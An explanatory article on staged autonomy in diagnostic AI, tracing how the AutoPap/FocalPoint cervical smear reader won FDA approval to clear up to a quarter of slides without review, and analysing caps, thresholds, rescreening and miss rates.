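# Staged autonomy in diagnostic AI: limits on unreviewed cases, quality-control rescreening and stepwise increases

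## What does it mean to let a diagnostic machine decide some cases alone?

Staged autonomy in diagnostic AI means gradually expanding a machine's power to decide medical cases alone, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. Usually the machine may only file cases as normal without requiring human review, and a human reads all the others. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the term, alongside "graduated authority", for the principle that a system's rights expand only as evidence of its reliability accumulates. The practice is older than the term, since US regulators approved such a machine, the AutoPap cervical smear reader, in 1998.

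### Why screening lends itself to automation

Screening tests people without symptoms to find disease early. Most of them are healthy, so most of the images are normal. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, put the share of chest X-rays with any abnormality at between 1% and 20%. They also suspect that long runs of normal films make radiologists more likely to stop searching too soon and miss something. Normal results are also common in some diagnostic work outside screening, including about 30–40% of large-bowel biopsies, according to Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*.

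The people who can do this reading are scarce. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, report that the United Kingdom has a 30% shortfall of radiologists, projected to reach 40% by 2028, and estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Laboratories that read cervical smears faced a similar shortage much earlier. Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani (2011), in *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, name staff shortages, the physical strain of microscope work and the consequences of missed abnormalities as the reasons for automating smear reading.

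For a cervical smear, or Pap test, a laboratory stains a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a specialist in examining cells, searches the slide under a microscope for cells of abnormal colour, shape or size. The cytotechnologist then passes abnormal slides to a pathologist, a physician who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue, according to the US occupational database O*NET OnLine. The federal laboratory rule in the eCFR requires a technical supervisor, normally a pathologist, to confirm every slide on which the cytotechnologist saw changes, from harmless reactive ones up to cancer.

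A second qualified person must re-read at least 10% of the slides that a cytotechnologist calls negative, and the laboratory can report the rest on the cytotechnologist's reading alone. The same rule forbids anyone to examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Within that maximum, the supervisor sets each screener's limit according to performance and reassesses it at least every six months. A laboratory that lets a machine file slides as negative is therefore giving it a power that cytotechnologists already have, subject to these conditions.

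The two mistakes a machine can make have very different consequences. When it sends a healthy person's image to a human reader, the reader spends some time on it and may raise a false alarm. When it files a diseased person's image as normal, quite possibly nobody looks again until symptoms appear or the next screening round comes. Nash and colleagues therefore want developers to put the detection of disease first. They report that in studies of chest films, software set very cautiously caught more than 99% of abnormal films but recognised only 28–67% of normal ones as normal. Even at that setting, the software can save a lot of work where nearly all images are normal.

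### Four roles for diagnostic software

Software can help with this work in four ways, and three of them leave every case with a person.

Some programs point at suspicious areas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls them computer-assisted detection devices when they work on radiology images. Smear laboratories have an equivalent, the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans the whole slide and then steers the microscope to about 22 fields of view for the cytotechnologist to judge. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) reports that systems of this type cut the area a person examines on a negative slide by roughly 70%. A person still makes the call on such a slide, but without seeing much of it.

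Other programs sort the queue so that a radiologist reads the urgent films first. A radiologist still reads every film, though the least urgent may wait a long time. US manufacturers of such triage software have to stress that it only flags and prioritises patients and is not meant to detect or diagnose disease, according to *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a text from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

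Software can also act as a second reader. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites that is testing whether software can replace one of the two readers, with a person still reading every mammogram.

In clearing, the software files a case as normal and nobody is required to read it. Schalekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, distinguish this from triage because it eliminates a reading rather than moving it. For example, the company Vara's breast-screening software received European certification in September 2026 to report normal mammograms without a radiologist's review, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

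Of the four, only clearing is autonomy in the sense used in staged autonomy. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) similarly defines a diagnostic system as autonomous when no mandatory human review takes place between its output and the clinical action that follows. Nash and colleagues sketch a workflow in which the treating doctor could still ask a radiologist to look at a film that the software had called normal. That film would still count as cleared, because the radiologist's review was not mandatory.

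A machine that clears cases alone first sets aside those it cannot assess. COBIx, a tool for bowel biopsies that Jia and colleagues describe, excludes slides that are out of focus or folded and sends them to a pathologist. The machine then scores each remaining case for how likely it is to be abnormal, and clears those that score below a preset threshold. The sort rate is the share of all cases that the machine clears. Raising the threshold raises the sort rate, but the machine also misses more disease.

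Jia and colleagues propose assigning some cases to the software alone, some to the clinician alone, and some to both together. They say there is little evidence that having software advise clinicians on every case improves overall performance, and some evidence that it anchors clinicians to a wrong diagnosis. They would not divide the cases by the software's confidence alone, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and have little information about the patient's history. Nash and colleagues illustrate why history matters with the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even when the chest X-ray is normal.

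### Counting the mistakes

To count a machine's mistakes, investigators need to know who was really ill. The method they take as the truth, called the reference standard, may be a biopsy, a panel of experts or later follow-up of the patients, and it is rarely beyond dispute. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, explain the basic measures with data on 2,162 men who all had a prostate biopsy, and assume for simplicity that the biopsy was always right. For chest X-rays, even "normal" has no agreed meaning, and a stricter definition leaves fewer films to clear. Nash and colleagues cite a study that used "normal" only for films without any chronic change or anatomical variation, and labelled films with minor findings "unremarkable" instead.

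Suppose a screening programme has 10,000 cases, and we know which 50 are diseased. The machine clears half of the 10,000 cases.

| | Diseased | Healthy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the machine | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |
| Sent to a human reader | 45 | 4,955 | 5,000 |
| All cases | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Five measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the machine catches, here by sending them to a reader: 45 of 50, or 90%.
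- The false-negative rate is the share of diseased cases that it calls normal: 5 of 50, or 10%. Sensitivity and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls normal: 4,995 of 9,950, or about 50%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are truly healthy: 4,995 of 5,000, or 99.9%.
- The miss rate among cleared cases is the share of cleared cases that are diseased: 5 of 5,000, or 0.1%. It is 100% minus the negative predictive value.

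A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this machine as 99.9% reliable when it calls a case normal, even though it misses one in ten diseased cases. Both figures come from the same five missed people, who make up 0.1% of everyone the machine cleared and 10% of everyone who was ill.

A machine that cleared 5,000 of the 10,000 cases at random would clear about 25 of the 50 diseased ones, for a negative predictive value of 99.5%. The machine in the table scores only 0.4 of a percentage point higher. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases were diseased, random clearing would reach 99.9%.

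Monaghan and colleagues give the general formula. With $p$ for prevalence, the share of all cases that are diseased,

$$\text{NPV} = \frac{\text{specificity} \times (1-p)}{(1-\text{sensitivity}) \times p + \text{specificity} \times (1-p)}$$

As $p$ shrinks, the first term of the denominator vanishes and the negative predictive value approaches 100%, almost regardless of how good the machine is. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50%, it is 99.9% when 0.5% of cases are diseased, 99% when 5% are, and 83% when half are. The last figure matters in practice because studies for regulatory approval commonly include about as many diseased cases as healthy ones to keep their size manageable. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, therefore advise radiologists to recalculate predictive values for the population they serve and never to rely on a single measure.

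Real studies show the same gap between negative predictive value and the share of disease detected. Vasilev and colleagues collected 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays, including one with about a million films from India. By their reconstruction of that study's counts, the software would have cleared 99.8% of the films, including 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones. It would have missed a third of the abnormal films despite a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

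Negative predictive value is the right measure for a woman who has just had a normal result, since she wants to know how likely it is that she is well. The false-negative rate matters more to whoever runs the programme and is accountable for the disease it misses.

Rarity, however, makes a machine's alarms less reliable. Of the 5,000 cases that the invented machine sends to a reader, fewer than 1% are diseased. Klontzas and colleagues give the example of a detector of blood clots in the lung with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. At a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of the detector's alarms would be false. When disease is rare, a "normal" result is more likely to be right than an alarm, which helps to explain why developers have sought autonomy for normal results first.

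The table leaves out the human readers, who also miss disease. Suppose that readers working through all 10,000 cases would find 40 of the 50 diseased ones. If four of the machine's five misses are among those 40, the machine and the readers together find 36. If the readers would have missed all five, they still find 40. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) points out that when researchers simulate clearing in mammography by removing cases from an existing set of human readings, sensitivity can only stay the same or fall, and specificity can only stay the same or rise. Clearing cases almost always means missing more cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms, so somebody has to decide how many missed cancers to accept for that reduction.

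### The safeguards

In a working clinic, nobody would notice the five missed cases in the table, because a patient with a normal result does not ordinarily go on to a biopsy. The machine's misses stay mixed in with thousands of healthy cases. Regulators, manufacturers and clinics have relied on three safeguards against such misses.

A cap on the sort rate limits the share of all cases that the machine may file as normal without human review. The AutoPap's cap is a quarter of slides. In rescreening, a person re-reads some of the cases already called normal, either a random sample or, in directed rescreening, those a machine ranks as most likely to be abnormal. Stepwise increases raise the cap only when clinical data support a higher one.

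## How did the first such machine come to be limited to a quarter of slides?

NeoPath, the manufacturer of the AutoPap, proposed the limit of a quarter. It had first asked the FDA to let the machine clear a third of slides, but an advisory panel turned it down. NeoPath returned with the lower figure and a much larger trial, and the second request succeeded.

### Approval as a second check

Alan Nelson founded NeoPath near Seattle in 1989. A year later the company was developing a machine to sort slides into normal and suspicious piles for less than a dollar a slide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*. Laboratories were under pressure to improve. Inspectors had found that two Californian laboratories misread 19% and 21% of sampled slides, and both had closed.

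Smears are hard for a computer to read because the cells overlap and clump. The AutoPap scans each slide with a video microscope, analyzes the images with algorithms, and ranks the slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*.

NeoPath originally wanted to automate smear reading entirely. It nearly ran out of cash at least twice, and at first settled for a smaller role because FDA policy kept shifting, according to *Smear Campaign* (1996), an account of the industry in the trade magazine In Vivo. On 29 September 1995 the FDA approved its machine, then called the AutoPap 300 QC, for rescreening only. The FDA's notice *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) restricts it to slides that a person has already read and found normal.

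In March 1996 the federal agency that enforced the laboratory rules let laboratories use the AutoPap to choose slides for rescreening, in place of the random 10% sample. This directed rescreening carried little risk because, at worst, the machine failed to pick out a slide that a person had already passed.

It also saved the laboratories nothing. Edward Kaufman, medical director of SmithKline Beecham's chain of laboratories, told In Vivo that the new devices only supplemented existing work, "so there is an added cost". His company was one of NeoPath's main customers. American laboratories were reading more than 50 million smears a year by hand, and a machine could reduce that work only if people no longer had to read some of the slides.

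### The rejection of 1996

In June 1996, NeoPath applied for that power in primary screening, the first reading of a slide, as a supplement to its existing approval. The FDA's panel of outside advisers on pathology devices met on 27 September and voted 8–1 against the application.

NeoPath wanted the AutoPap to replace people for the third of smears it considered easiest to recognise as normal. In its evidence from 700 specimens, people had missed 173 abnormal ones and the machine had missed 37, according to *Pap results not left up to computers* (Associated Press, in the Roanoke Times, 1996). The advisers accepted that the machine was good at detecting one type of cervical cancer, but they were not convinced that it matched people at finding precancerous changes, which matter most in screening because doctors can cure them completely.

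The 700 specimens were also unrepresentative of a working laboratory's slides. At least a quarter were abnormal, whereas a cytotechnologist might expect two or three abnormal slides in every 100. The sample therefore cannot show how many women would get a wrong result if a laboratory stopped looking at a third of its slides.

The panel's chairman, Timothy O'Leary of the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, said that an error of 1 or 2%, applied to 60 million smears a year, would be "a whole lot of additional mistakes". Taken literally, that is 600,000 to 1.2 million mistakes. But the machine would have cleared at most a third of those smears, which reduces the figure to between 200,000 and 400,000. Not all of those would be additional, since human readers would have missed some of the same slides. To find out how many, someone had to test both ways of working on the same slides.

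The panel called for prospective studies comparing conventional review with AutoPap review, according to an *In Brief* item in The Gray Sheet, a device industry newsletter. In a prospective study, investigators collect slides as they arrive in the laboratory instead of choosing them from an archive.

The share of slides that the machine might clear was still unsettled the following spring. Noller (1997) told fellow physicians in *Computerization of Pap Smear Screening* that it was "usually 10-30%". Japan approved the AutoPap for primary screening that March. In August, NeoPath amended its American application with prospective data from about 31,500 slides, according to Medtech Insight's *In Brief*.

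### The trial

*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) reports the comparison, which covered 25,124 slides from five laboratories. Each slide went through both arms, so a difference between the arms could not come from one group of women being sicker.

| | Current practice | AutoPap-assisted practice |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | A cytotechnologist reads every slide | The machine files about 25% as normal, and a cytotechnologist reads the other 75% or so with the machine's ranking score for each |
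| Second reading | A random 10% | About 15%, taken from the highest-ranking slides |

Whenever the two arms disagreed about the diagnosis or about whether the sample was good enough to read, the investigators used a further process to determine the truth. They did not do this for slides on which the arms agreed.

AutoPap-assisted practice was better at identifying abnormal slides, whether the investigators counted all results of ASCUS (atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance, the mildest abnormal result) or worse, or only low-grade lesions, the next step up, or worse. The two arms recognised inadequate samples equally well. Wilbur and colleagues also report better specificity with the machine, so the gain in detection did not come from calling more healthy women abnormal.

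Oncology NEWS International reports that in the trial the AutoPap helped laboratories catch 33% more abnormal cells, including two possible cancers that technicians had missed, and improved on false positives by 16%. Because these are relative gains, they cannot be used to work out what share of the diseased women either arm missed, which is the figure needed to answer O'Leary's objection.

This was much better evidence than the 700 specimens, but it compared two ways of running a laboratory that differed in several respects. In the AutoPap arm, the cytotechnologists knew how suspicious the machine had rated each slide, and the second readings went to the highest-ranking slides instead of a small random sample. Either change could raise detection without the machine clearing any slides.

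Suppose that 100 slides are abnormal and that current practice finds 80 of them. In the other arm, the machine files five of the 100 as normal, and nobody ever looks at them. The cytotechnologists, helped by the ranking, find 85 of the remaining 95. The new arrangement therefore finds more abnormal slides, but a laboratory that used the ranking and still read every slide might have found some of the five as well. The trial is thus stronger evidence for combining the ranking with unread slides than for the decision to leave a quarter of slides unread.

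The method of settling disagreements also has a weakness, because a diseased woman's slide counted as normal if both arms called it normal. McCrory, Matchar and Bastian (1999), in *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, a report for the US government, advise against this kind of analysis in general. They wanted investigators to verify every patient with at least one positive test, and to check a random sample of women with negative results by colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument. The AutoPap had by then been on the market as a primary screener for nine months, but they had too little data on that use to assess its cost-effectiveness, and they asked for more reliable estimates of its sensitivity and specificity.

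The investigators also had a stake in the result. Wilbur, Prey and colleagues' later paper from the same trials, *AutoPap System Detection of Infections and Benign Cellular Changes*, lists NeoPath as one of Wilbur's affiliations. Two of his co-authors worked at SmithKline Beecham's laboratories in St. Louis and Atlanta, which already used the machine. An independent repetition would have been useful, although companies commonly run the trials of their own devices and laboratories that own a machine are the natural place to test it.

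### The vote and the terms

The panel took up the application again on 28 January 1998. The FDA gave slightly less than its customary 15 days' notice, citing "some urgency" to a public discussion. Its announcement, *Hematology and Pathology Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (1998), describes a device that would select some smears for "no further review", the label that cleared slides have carried since. The panel voted 8–0 to recommend approval with conditions, as reported in The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

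The FDA approved the AutoPap Primary Screening System on 5 May 1998, 23 months after it had received the application. The agency's record of the decision, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, sets these terms:

- The machine identifies up to 25% of successfully processed slides as requiring no further review.
- It identifies at least 15% of all successfully processed slides for a second manual review.
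- Laboratories may use it only on conventional smears, and not on slides that they have designated as high risk.
- Trained staff operate it under a qualified supervisor or laboratory director.

If a laboratory runs 1,000 eligible slides through the machine, it may file up to 250 without a person reading them. People read the other 750 or more, and at least 150 slides get a second reading. Descriptions of the scheme differ on whether any of those 150 come from the slides filed unread.

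The first figure is a maximum, which the machine may not reach. The machine can never clear slides that score above a fixed threshold, according to Titus (2006) in *How Pap test automation is playing out*, a report based on interviews with laboratories. It therefore clears fewer slides when a batch contains many suspicious ones.

The ceiling also applies only to slides that are not high risk and that the machine processes successfully. If a laboratory receives 1,000 slides, of which 100 are high risk and the machine fails to process another 50, it can clear at most a quarter of the remaining 850, or 212. The laboratory's overall sort rate is then about 21%.

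A slide counts as high risk if the doctor who sent it asked for special handling because of a concern such as an earlier abnormal smear, an HIV infection or bleeding after the menopause. The laboratory can also classify slides as high risk under its own procedures. Excluding high-risk slides keeps the machine from clearing the women most likely to be ill.

Some users told Titus that this was backwards, because if the machine improved detection, the women at highest risk were getting the less sensitive test. The FDA had reportedly argued that high-risk cases would push other abnormal slides down the ranking. One user replied that this was very unlikely in practice and that the fixed threshold would in any case keep abnormal slides out of the cleared group. The threshold answers the worry about clearing, but not entirely the worry about ranking, because a slide pushed down the order might lose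 its second reading. The users' complaint is about the ranking, and a laboratory could have the machine rank high-risk slides while still requiring a person to read every one.

### Why a quarter

Nelson, NeoPath's chief executive, explained the figure to The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory executives, shortly after the panel's second vote. "We made a strategic decision not to request the highest sort rate," he said, meaning the highest rate the company thought the machine could handle. At 25%, the company could demonstrate that the machine was superior.

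He expected the limit to rise. NeoPath would keep training the algorithms, and after each improvement it expected to confirm the gain with clinical data and win approval for a higher sort rate. The Dark Report called this an incremental strategy. The plan is an early and quite explicit version of staged autonomy, and it came from the manufacturer.

Nelson presented the modest request as foresight and said that in retrospect it had been the right decision. But sixteen months earlier, his company had asked for a third of slides and lost the vote eight to one. That defeat probably influenced the new figure as much as any long-term plan did.

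NeoPath proposed letting the machine clear a quarter of slides, the trial tested about that share, and the FDA approved it as the maximum. The limit did not come from a calculation of how many missed cancers would be acceptable. Clearing 30% might have been just as safe, but the trial had not tested it.

### The rival view

NeoPath's main competitor, Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, had built a different kind of machine, called Papnet. It searched a slide for the cells most likely to be abnormal, 64 in the 1990 design and 128 later, and displayed them on a screen for a cytotechnologist to judge. The FDA had approved Papnet in November 1995, also only for slides that people had already called normal.

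Jack Henneman, a Neuromedical executive, told The Dark Report, "Our philosophy is that a human should make the ultimate diagnosis." He argued that cytotechnologists and pathologists have clinically valuable knowledge, especially in a city hospital that sees many women at high risk. The FDA's exclusion of high-risk slides partly addresses his argument, because a person still reads the slides of the women he had most in mind.

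Neuromedical also wanted approval for automated primary screening, the first reading of a slide, and expected to get it in about 18 months. The two companies disagreed about whether a person had to see something from every slide. With Papnet, a person would always see some cells, but only 128 out of perhaps 300,000. If the software missed the abnormal cells, the person making the "ultimate diagnosis" would be judging pictures of healthy ones. Human review of this kind therefore protects women much better against the software's false alarms than against its omissions.

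Each company's principle suited its product. Neuromedical could not offer laboratories a machine that worked without people. It recommended charging patients $35 for a Papnet check and advertised directly to women. The College of American Pathologists complained to the FDA that the company was exaggerating the errors of ordinary smear reading to frighten women. The two firms also accused each other of misleading comparisons. Mark Rutenberg, Neuromedical's chief executive, claimed that NeoPath's method would improve detection by 2–4% and his own by up to 30%. Nelson called such figures misrepresentations and said they had once caused NeoPath's share price to fall.

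A week before the panel's second vote, O'Leary and others at the Armed Forces Institute published an independent test of Neuromedical's Papnet on 5,478 smears that technicians had called normal. Papnet flagged six slides with unusual cells, but experts found that none of these cells were even precancerous. Papnet cost $9.38 a slide, compared with about $3 for a technician's examination. By February 1998 Neuromedical's shares were trading below $3, down from $24 two years earlier.

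### What NeoPath stood to gain

Three days after the approval, Nelson told financial analysts that the AutoPap could cut laboratories' labour costs by 25% and raise productivity by 33%, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Primary Screener Use Would Reduce Labor Costs 25%*. Both numbers follow from the ceiling, because reading 75 slides instead of 100 is a quarter less work, which lets the same staff handle a third more slides.

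The sum leaves out the second readings. A laboratory that reads 1,000 slides and rescreens about 100 carries out 1,100 readings. If the machine clears the full quarter, the laboratory carries out 750 first readings and at least 150 second ones, or 900. That saves about 18%, assuming that every reading takes equally long and that the 150 second readings replace the old random sample. Laboratories also had to pay for the machine, and Oncology NEWS International put the extra cost of AutoPap screening at $8 to $12 a smear.

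A higher sort rate would have made the machine more attractive, and NeoPath had arranged to profit from such improvements. In September 1998 it signed a four-year contract with SmithKline Beecham's laboratories, which agreed to use no other automated smear reader. NeoPath's *Equipment User Agreement* defines the "No Review" rate as the percentage of eligible slides that the machine marks as needing no human review. Under a clause headed "Workload Reduction Adjustment", SmithKline would pay a confidential additional amount for each slide once NeoPath delivered an FDA-approved upgrade. The clause does not mention a higher sort rate, but few other upgrades would have reduced the workload as directly.

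So the company that was to gather the evidence for each increase would also earn money from the increase. The FDA therefore could not rely on the company to argue for caution, but this does not make the incremental strategy unsound, since the agency would still have had to approve every step.

NeoPath lost its independence before it could carry out the strategy. In June 1999 AutoCyte, another maker of smear-testing equipment, agreed to buy it for about $107 million. That was $6.12 a share, down from a peak of $30.50 in September 1996, the month of the panel's rejection, according to The Seattle Times' *Neopath Being Sold To Autocyte* (1999).

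The merged company, TriPath, changed the AutoPap's name to FocalPoint. In 2001 the FDA extended the approval to SurePath slides, which laboratories prepare from cells suspended in liquid. The medical technology company BD later took over the product and sold it as the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler, while Papnet disappeared from the American market, as Pantanowitz and colleagues recount. In 2006, eight years after Nelson predicted higher sort rates, American laboratories were still using the machine with a limit of 25% of slides.

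## What does a limit on the machine's share protect against?

FocalPoint clears a slide only if the slide scores below a set threshold and cleared slides make up no more than a quarter of the batch. The two rules protect against different failures.

### From score to decision

The machine scores each slide and then ranks the slides within their batch (BD 2022, user's manual). Slides it cannot process go to a person, sometimes after another try on the machine.

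*Implementation of 'No Further Review' (NFR) using the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (Denton, Nuttall and colleagues, 2013), a guide, no longer in force, for the English screening programme, describes how the machine applies a 25% limit to each batch. If 25% or less of the batch scores below the threshold, the machine clears all of those slides. If the share is higher, it clears the lowest-scoring 25% of the batch and sends the rest to a person. In England, a person also gave every cleared slide a rapid review.

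Suppose a laboratory runs batches of 1,000 slides, and in an ordinary batch 230 of them score below the threshold.

| Batch | Slides below the threshold | Cleared by a threshold alone | Cleared by a fixed quarter alone | Cleared by a threshold with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 230 | 230 | 250 | 230 |
| More suspicious slides | 150 | 150 | 250 | 150 |
| Fewer suspicious slides | 350 | 350 | 250 | 250 |

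A threshold keeps the same standard, so it clears fewer slides when the patients are sicker. A rule that always cleared a quarter of the slides would become more lenient as the patients became sicker. In the second batch, it would clear 100 slides that score above the threshold.

The third batch may come from healthier women, but a change in the laboratory could produce the same numbers. *Method for cytological system dynamic normalization*, a NeoPath patent by Lee, Nelson and colleagues, reports that normal slides with darker staining tend to score higher. Paler staining would presumably lower the scores, including those of slides from diseased women. With only a threshold, the machine would clear more and more slides as the staining got paler, but the cap stops it at 250.

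The cap also helps the laboratory monitor the threshold. Normally, the cap sends almost no slides that score below the threshold to a person. Denton and colleagues point out that a rise in their number suggests that the threshold no longer suits the laboratory's slides. If such slides exceed 5% of the last 1,000, the machine calculates a new threshold but does not apply it automatically.

### Where the threshold comes from

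The same threshold would give different sensitivity and specificity in different laboratories, because their slides differ. Lee and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that serves clinics for sexually transmitted diseases. It receives more abnormal slides, and even its normal slides show more inflammation and harmless cell changes.

Their method sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of recent scores. It uses up to 2,100 slides, counting the latest 300 four times each, the 600 before them twice each, and the 1,200 before those once each. It leaves out slides with very high scores so that a run of clearly abnormal slides doesn't raise the threshold.

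In England, the manufacturer set the threshold using at least 1,000 consecutive slides from the local laboratory and repeated the calibration every month. This method ties the threshold to the percentage of slides the machine clears. If a laboratory's patients gradually become sicker and each calibration restores the old percentage, the machine starts to clear slides it would previously have sent to a person.

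The English rules partly guarded against this. If the cleared share fell by five percentage points (for example, from 23% to 18%) in at least three consecutive batches, the laboratory had to ask the distributor to investigate. The distributor would then ask whether the screened population had changed.

The rules also excluded women outside the screening ages of 25 to 64, because younger women have more abnormalities and can distort the calibration. When publicity suddenly brought in many women from a particularly high-risk age group, the laboratory had to request urgent recalibration. But if recalibration keeps the share of cases the machine clears constant, the machine becomes more lenient just when more of the women are ill. Calibrating to a constant detection rate would be safer, but it requires knowing which women are ill.

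### The cost of the last step

Suppose a screening programme has 100,000 cases, 1,000 of them diseased, and a machine ranks them all by score. The lowest-scoring quarter contains 20 diseased cases, and the next quarter contains 60.

| Cases cleared | Diseased cases among them | Miss rate among cleared cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring quarter (25,000) | 20 | 0.8 per 1,000 |
| Next quarter (25,000) | 60 | 2.4 per 1,000 |
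| Both quarters (50,000) | 80 | 1.6 per 1,000 |

If the manufacturer wanted to raise the limit from 25% to 50%, it could report that the miss rate would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 per 1,000. The negative predictive value would barely change, from 99.92% to 99.84%. But among the patients who would lose their human reading because of the increase, the miss rate would be 2.4 per 1,000, three times the rate under the 25% limit.

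The increase doubles the readings saved and quadruples the diseased cases cleared, from 20 to 80. The programme saves 1,250 readings for each diseased case it clears in the first quarter, and about 417 in the second. Human readers would also have missed some of the 60 additional cases, so the net increase in missed cases is smaller than 60.

An average miss rate can hide a breach of the programme's own standard. If the programme tolerates two misses per 1,000 cleared cases, clearing half of all cases meets the standard, with 1.6 misses per 1,000. But the second quarter of cases would fail on its own, and the overall rate is within the limit only because the first quarter has so few misses.

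More generally, let $m(t)$ be the miss rate among the cases at position $t$ in the ranking, where 0 is the least suspicious case and 1 the most suspicious. At a sort rate of $s$, the average miss rate among all cleared cases is

$$\bar{m}(s) = \frac{1}{s}\int_0^s m(t)\,dt$$

If the machine ranks well, $m(t)$ rises with $t$, so the rate at the edge, $m(s)$, is higher than the average across all cleared cases. Under a 25% limit, the last cases cleared therefore have a disease rate above 0.8 per 1,000. Ten of every 1,000 cases in this programme are diseased, so once the rate at the edge reaches that level, clearing those cases is no better than clearing cases at random.

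In 2006, when the American limit was 25%, Titus reported that many European laboratories let FocalPoint clear up to 50% of slides.

### What a cap can and cannot do

A cap limits the harm even when the scores are wrong. Suppose a faulty software update makes the scores in this programme meaningless, so that the machine in effect clears cases at random. With a cap of a quarter, it clears about 250 of the 1,000 diseased cases, and people still read the other 750. With a cap of a half, it clears about 500. A threshold doesn't limit the harm in this way because it depends on the scores.

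When the machine's confidence scores are informative, a cap also restricts it to its easiest cases. Neural networks are often overconfident, but they still tend to be more confident when right than when wrong, according to research that Jia and colleagues cite.

*FocalPoint slide classification algorithms show robust performance in classification of high-grade lesions* (Parker, Foti and Wilbur, 2004) tested the ranking on 1,275 slides, 124 of which showed serious precancer or cancer. FocalPoint cleared none of the 124. It rated 21 unsatisfactory and placed 83% of the other 103 in the top two-fifths of the slides it sent for review.

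However, a cap limits how many patients the machine clears, not how many of them are ill. If 30 of the 1,000 diseased cases had a rare type of cancer that the software scored as entirely normal, all 30 would fit easily among the 25,000 cleared cases. Their scores would be so low that the machine would clear them even if the programme cut the limit to 5%. They would add only 0.03 percentage points to the share of cases below the threshold, so nobody would notice the increase.

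Jia and colleagues describe such errors in studies of a prostate cancer tool, which performed poorly on uncommon forms of the disease, such as foamy gland carcinoma, and on tumours that hormone treatment had altered. They suggest that clinicians review the kinds of cases the software is known to get wrong, but this works only after someone has discovered the weakness.

The FocalPoint test offers slight evidence of the same problem. Five of the slides showed adenocarcinoma in situ, a precancer of the gland cells. Parker and colleagues' percentages imply that none of the five ranked in the top fifth, compared with about 60% of the other serious cases. But five slides is a very small sample, and the machine sent all of them to a person.

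In the same test, FocalPoint rated the slides for 18 of the 87 cancers unsatisfactory. It automatically sends such slides to a person, and this simpler safeguard, rather than the threshold or the cap, protected these women.

A cap also does not guarantee anything to an individual patient. If the machine wrongly clears a woman's slide, human review of three-quarters of the others does not help her. When the cap takes effect, her chance of a human reading depends on the rest of the batch. A person might read her slide if many others in the batch have lower suspicion scores, but not if more of the others have higher ones.

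### Should high-risk patients be left out?

A cap applies equally to all patients, but the AutoPap's approved terms also exclude high-risk slides, reportedly because the FDA feared that these slides would push other abnormal slides down the ranking. Some laboratory users replied that the threshold keeps such slides from being cleared, and they were largely right.

Their argument has two small exceptions. First, in the third batch of the first table, the cap sends 100 slides to a person even though they score below the threshold. If the laboratory adds 100 high-risk slides with high scores, the batch grows to 1,100 and the cap rises from 250 to 275. The machine then clears 25 ordinary slides that a person would otherwise have read. Second, a threshold based on a percentile may rise if high-risk slides enter the calibration.

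England accepted these risks but set rules to manage them. Denton and colleagues allowed the machine to clear samples from colposcopy clinics, which examine women more closely, and from women with earlier abnormal results. Laboratories had to spread samples from all sources across their batches, and to calibrate separately for each population when they served two different ones.

More likely, a slide pushed down the ranking loses its second reading. According to BD, FocalPoint chooses slides for a second reading from the highest-scoring ones that people have called negative, so slides already found to be abnormal do not take up places. But suppose 100 high-risk slides join a batch of 1,000, and 40 of them score high and look normal to the first reader. The 15% minimum now provides 165 second readings instead of 150. The 40 slides take the 15 new places and displace 25 other slides. The laboratory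 can avoid this by rereading the high-risk slides separately, since 15% is only a minimum.

The users' other argument, that high-risk patients deserve the more sensitive method, is a good reason to let the machine rank their slides. One laboratory that Titus describes did so and then had a person screen all of them, even though the approved terms appeared to forbid it.

A low score is a poor argument for letting the machine clear high-risk women, because the same score means a higher risk in a sicker group. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 high-risk women are diseased, and the threshold that cleared the lowest-scoring quarter of the 100,000 cases again lets through 2% of the diseased and about 25% of the healthy. The machine then clears 20 diseased women and about 2,270 healthy ones, so the miss rate among cleared cases is 8.7 per 1,000 instead of 0.8. If healthy women in this group also score higher,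 as Lee and colleagues would expect, the machine clears fewer of them and the miss rate is higher still.

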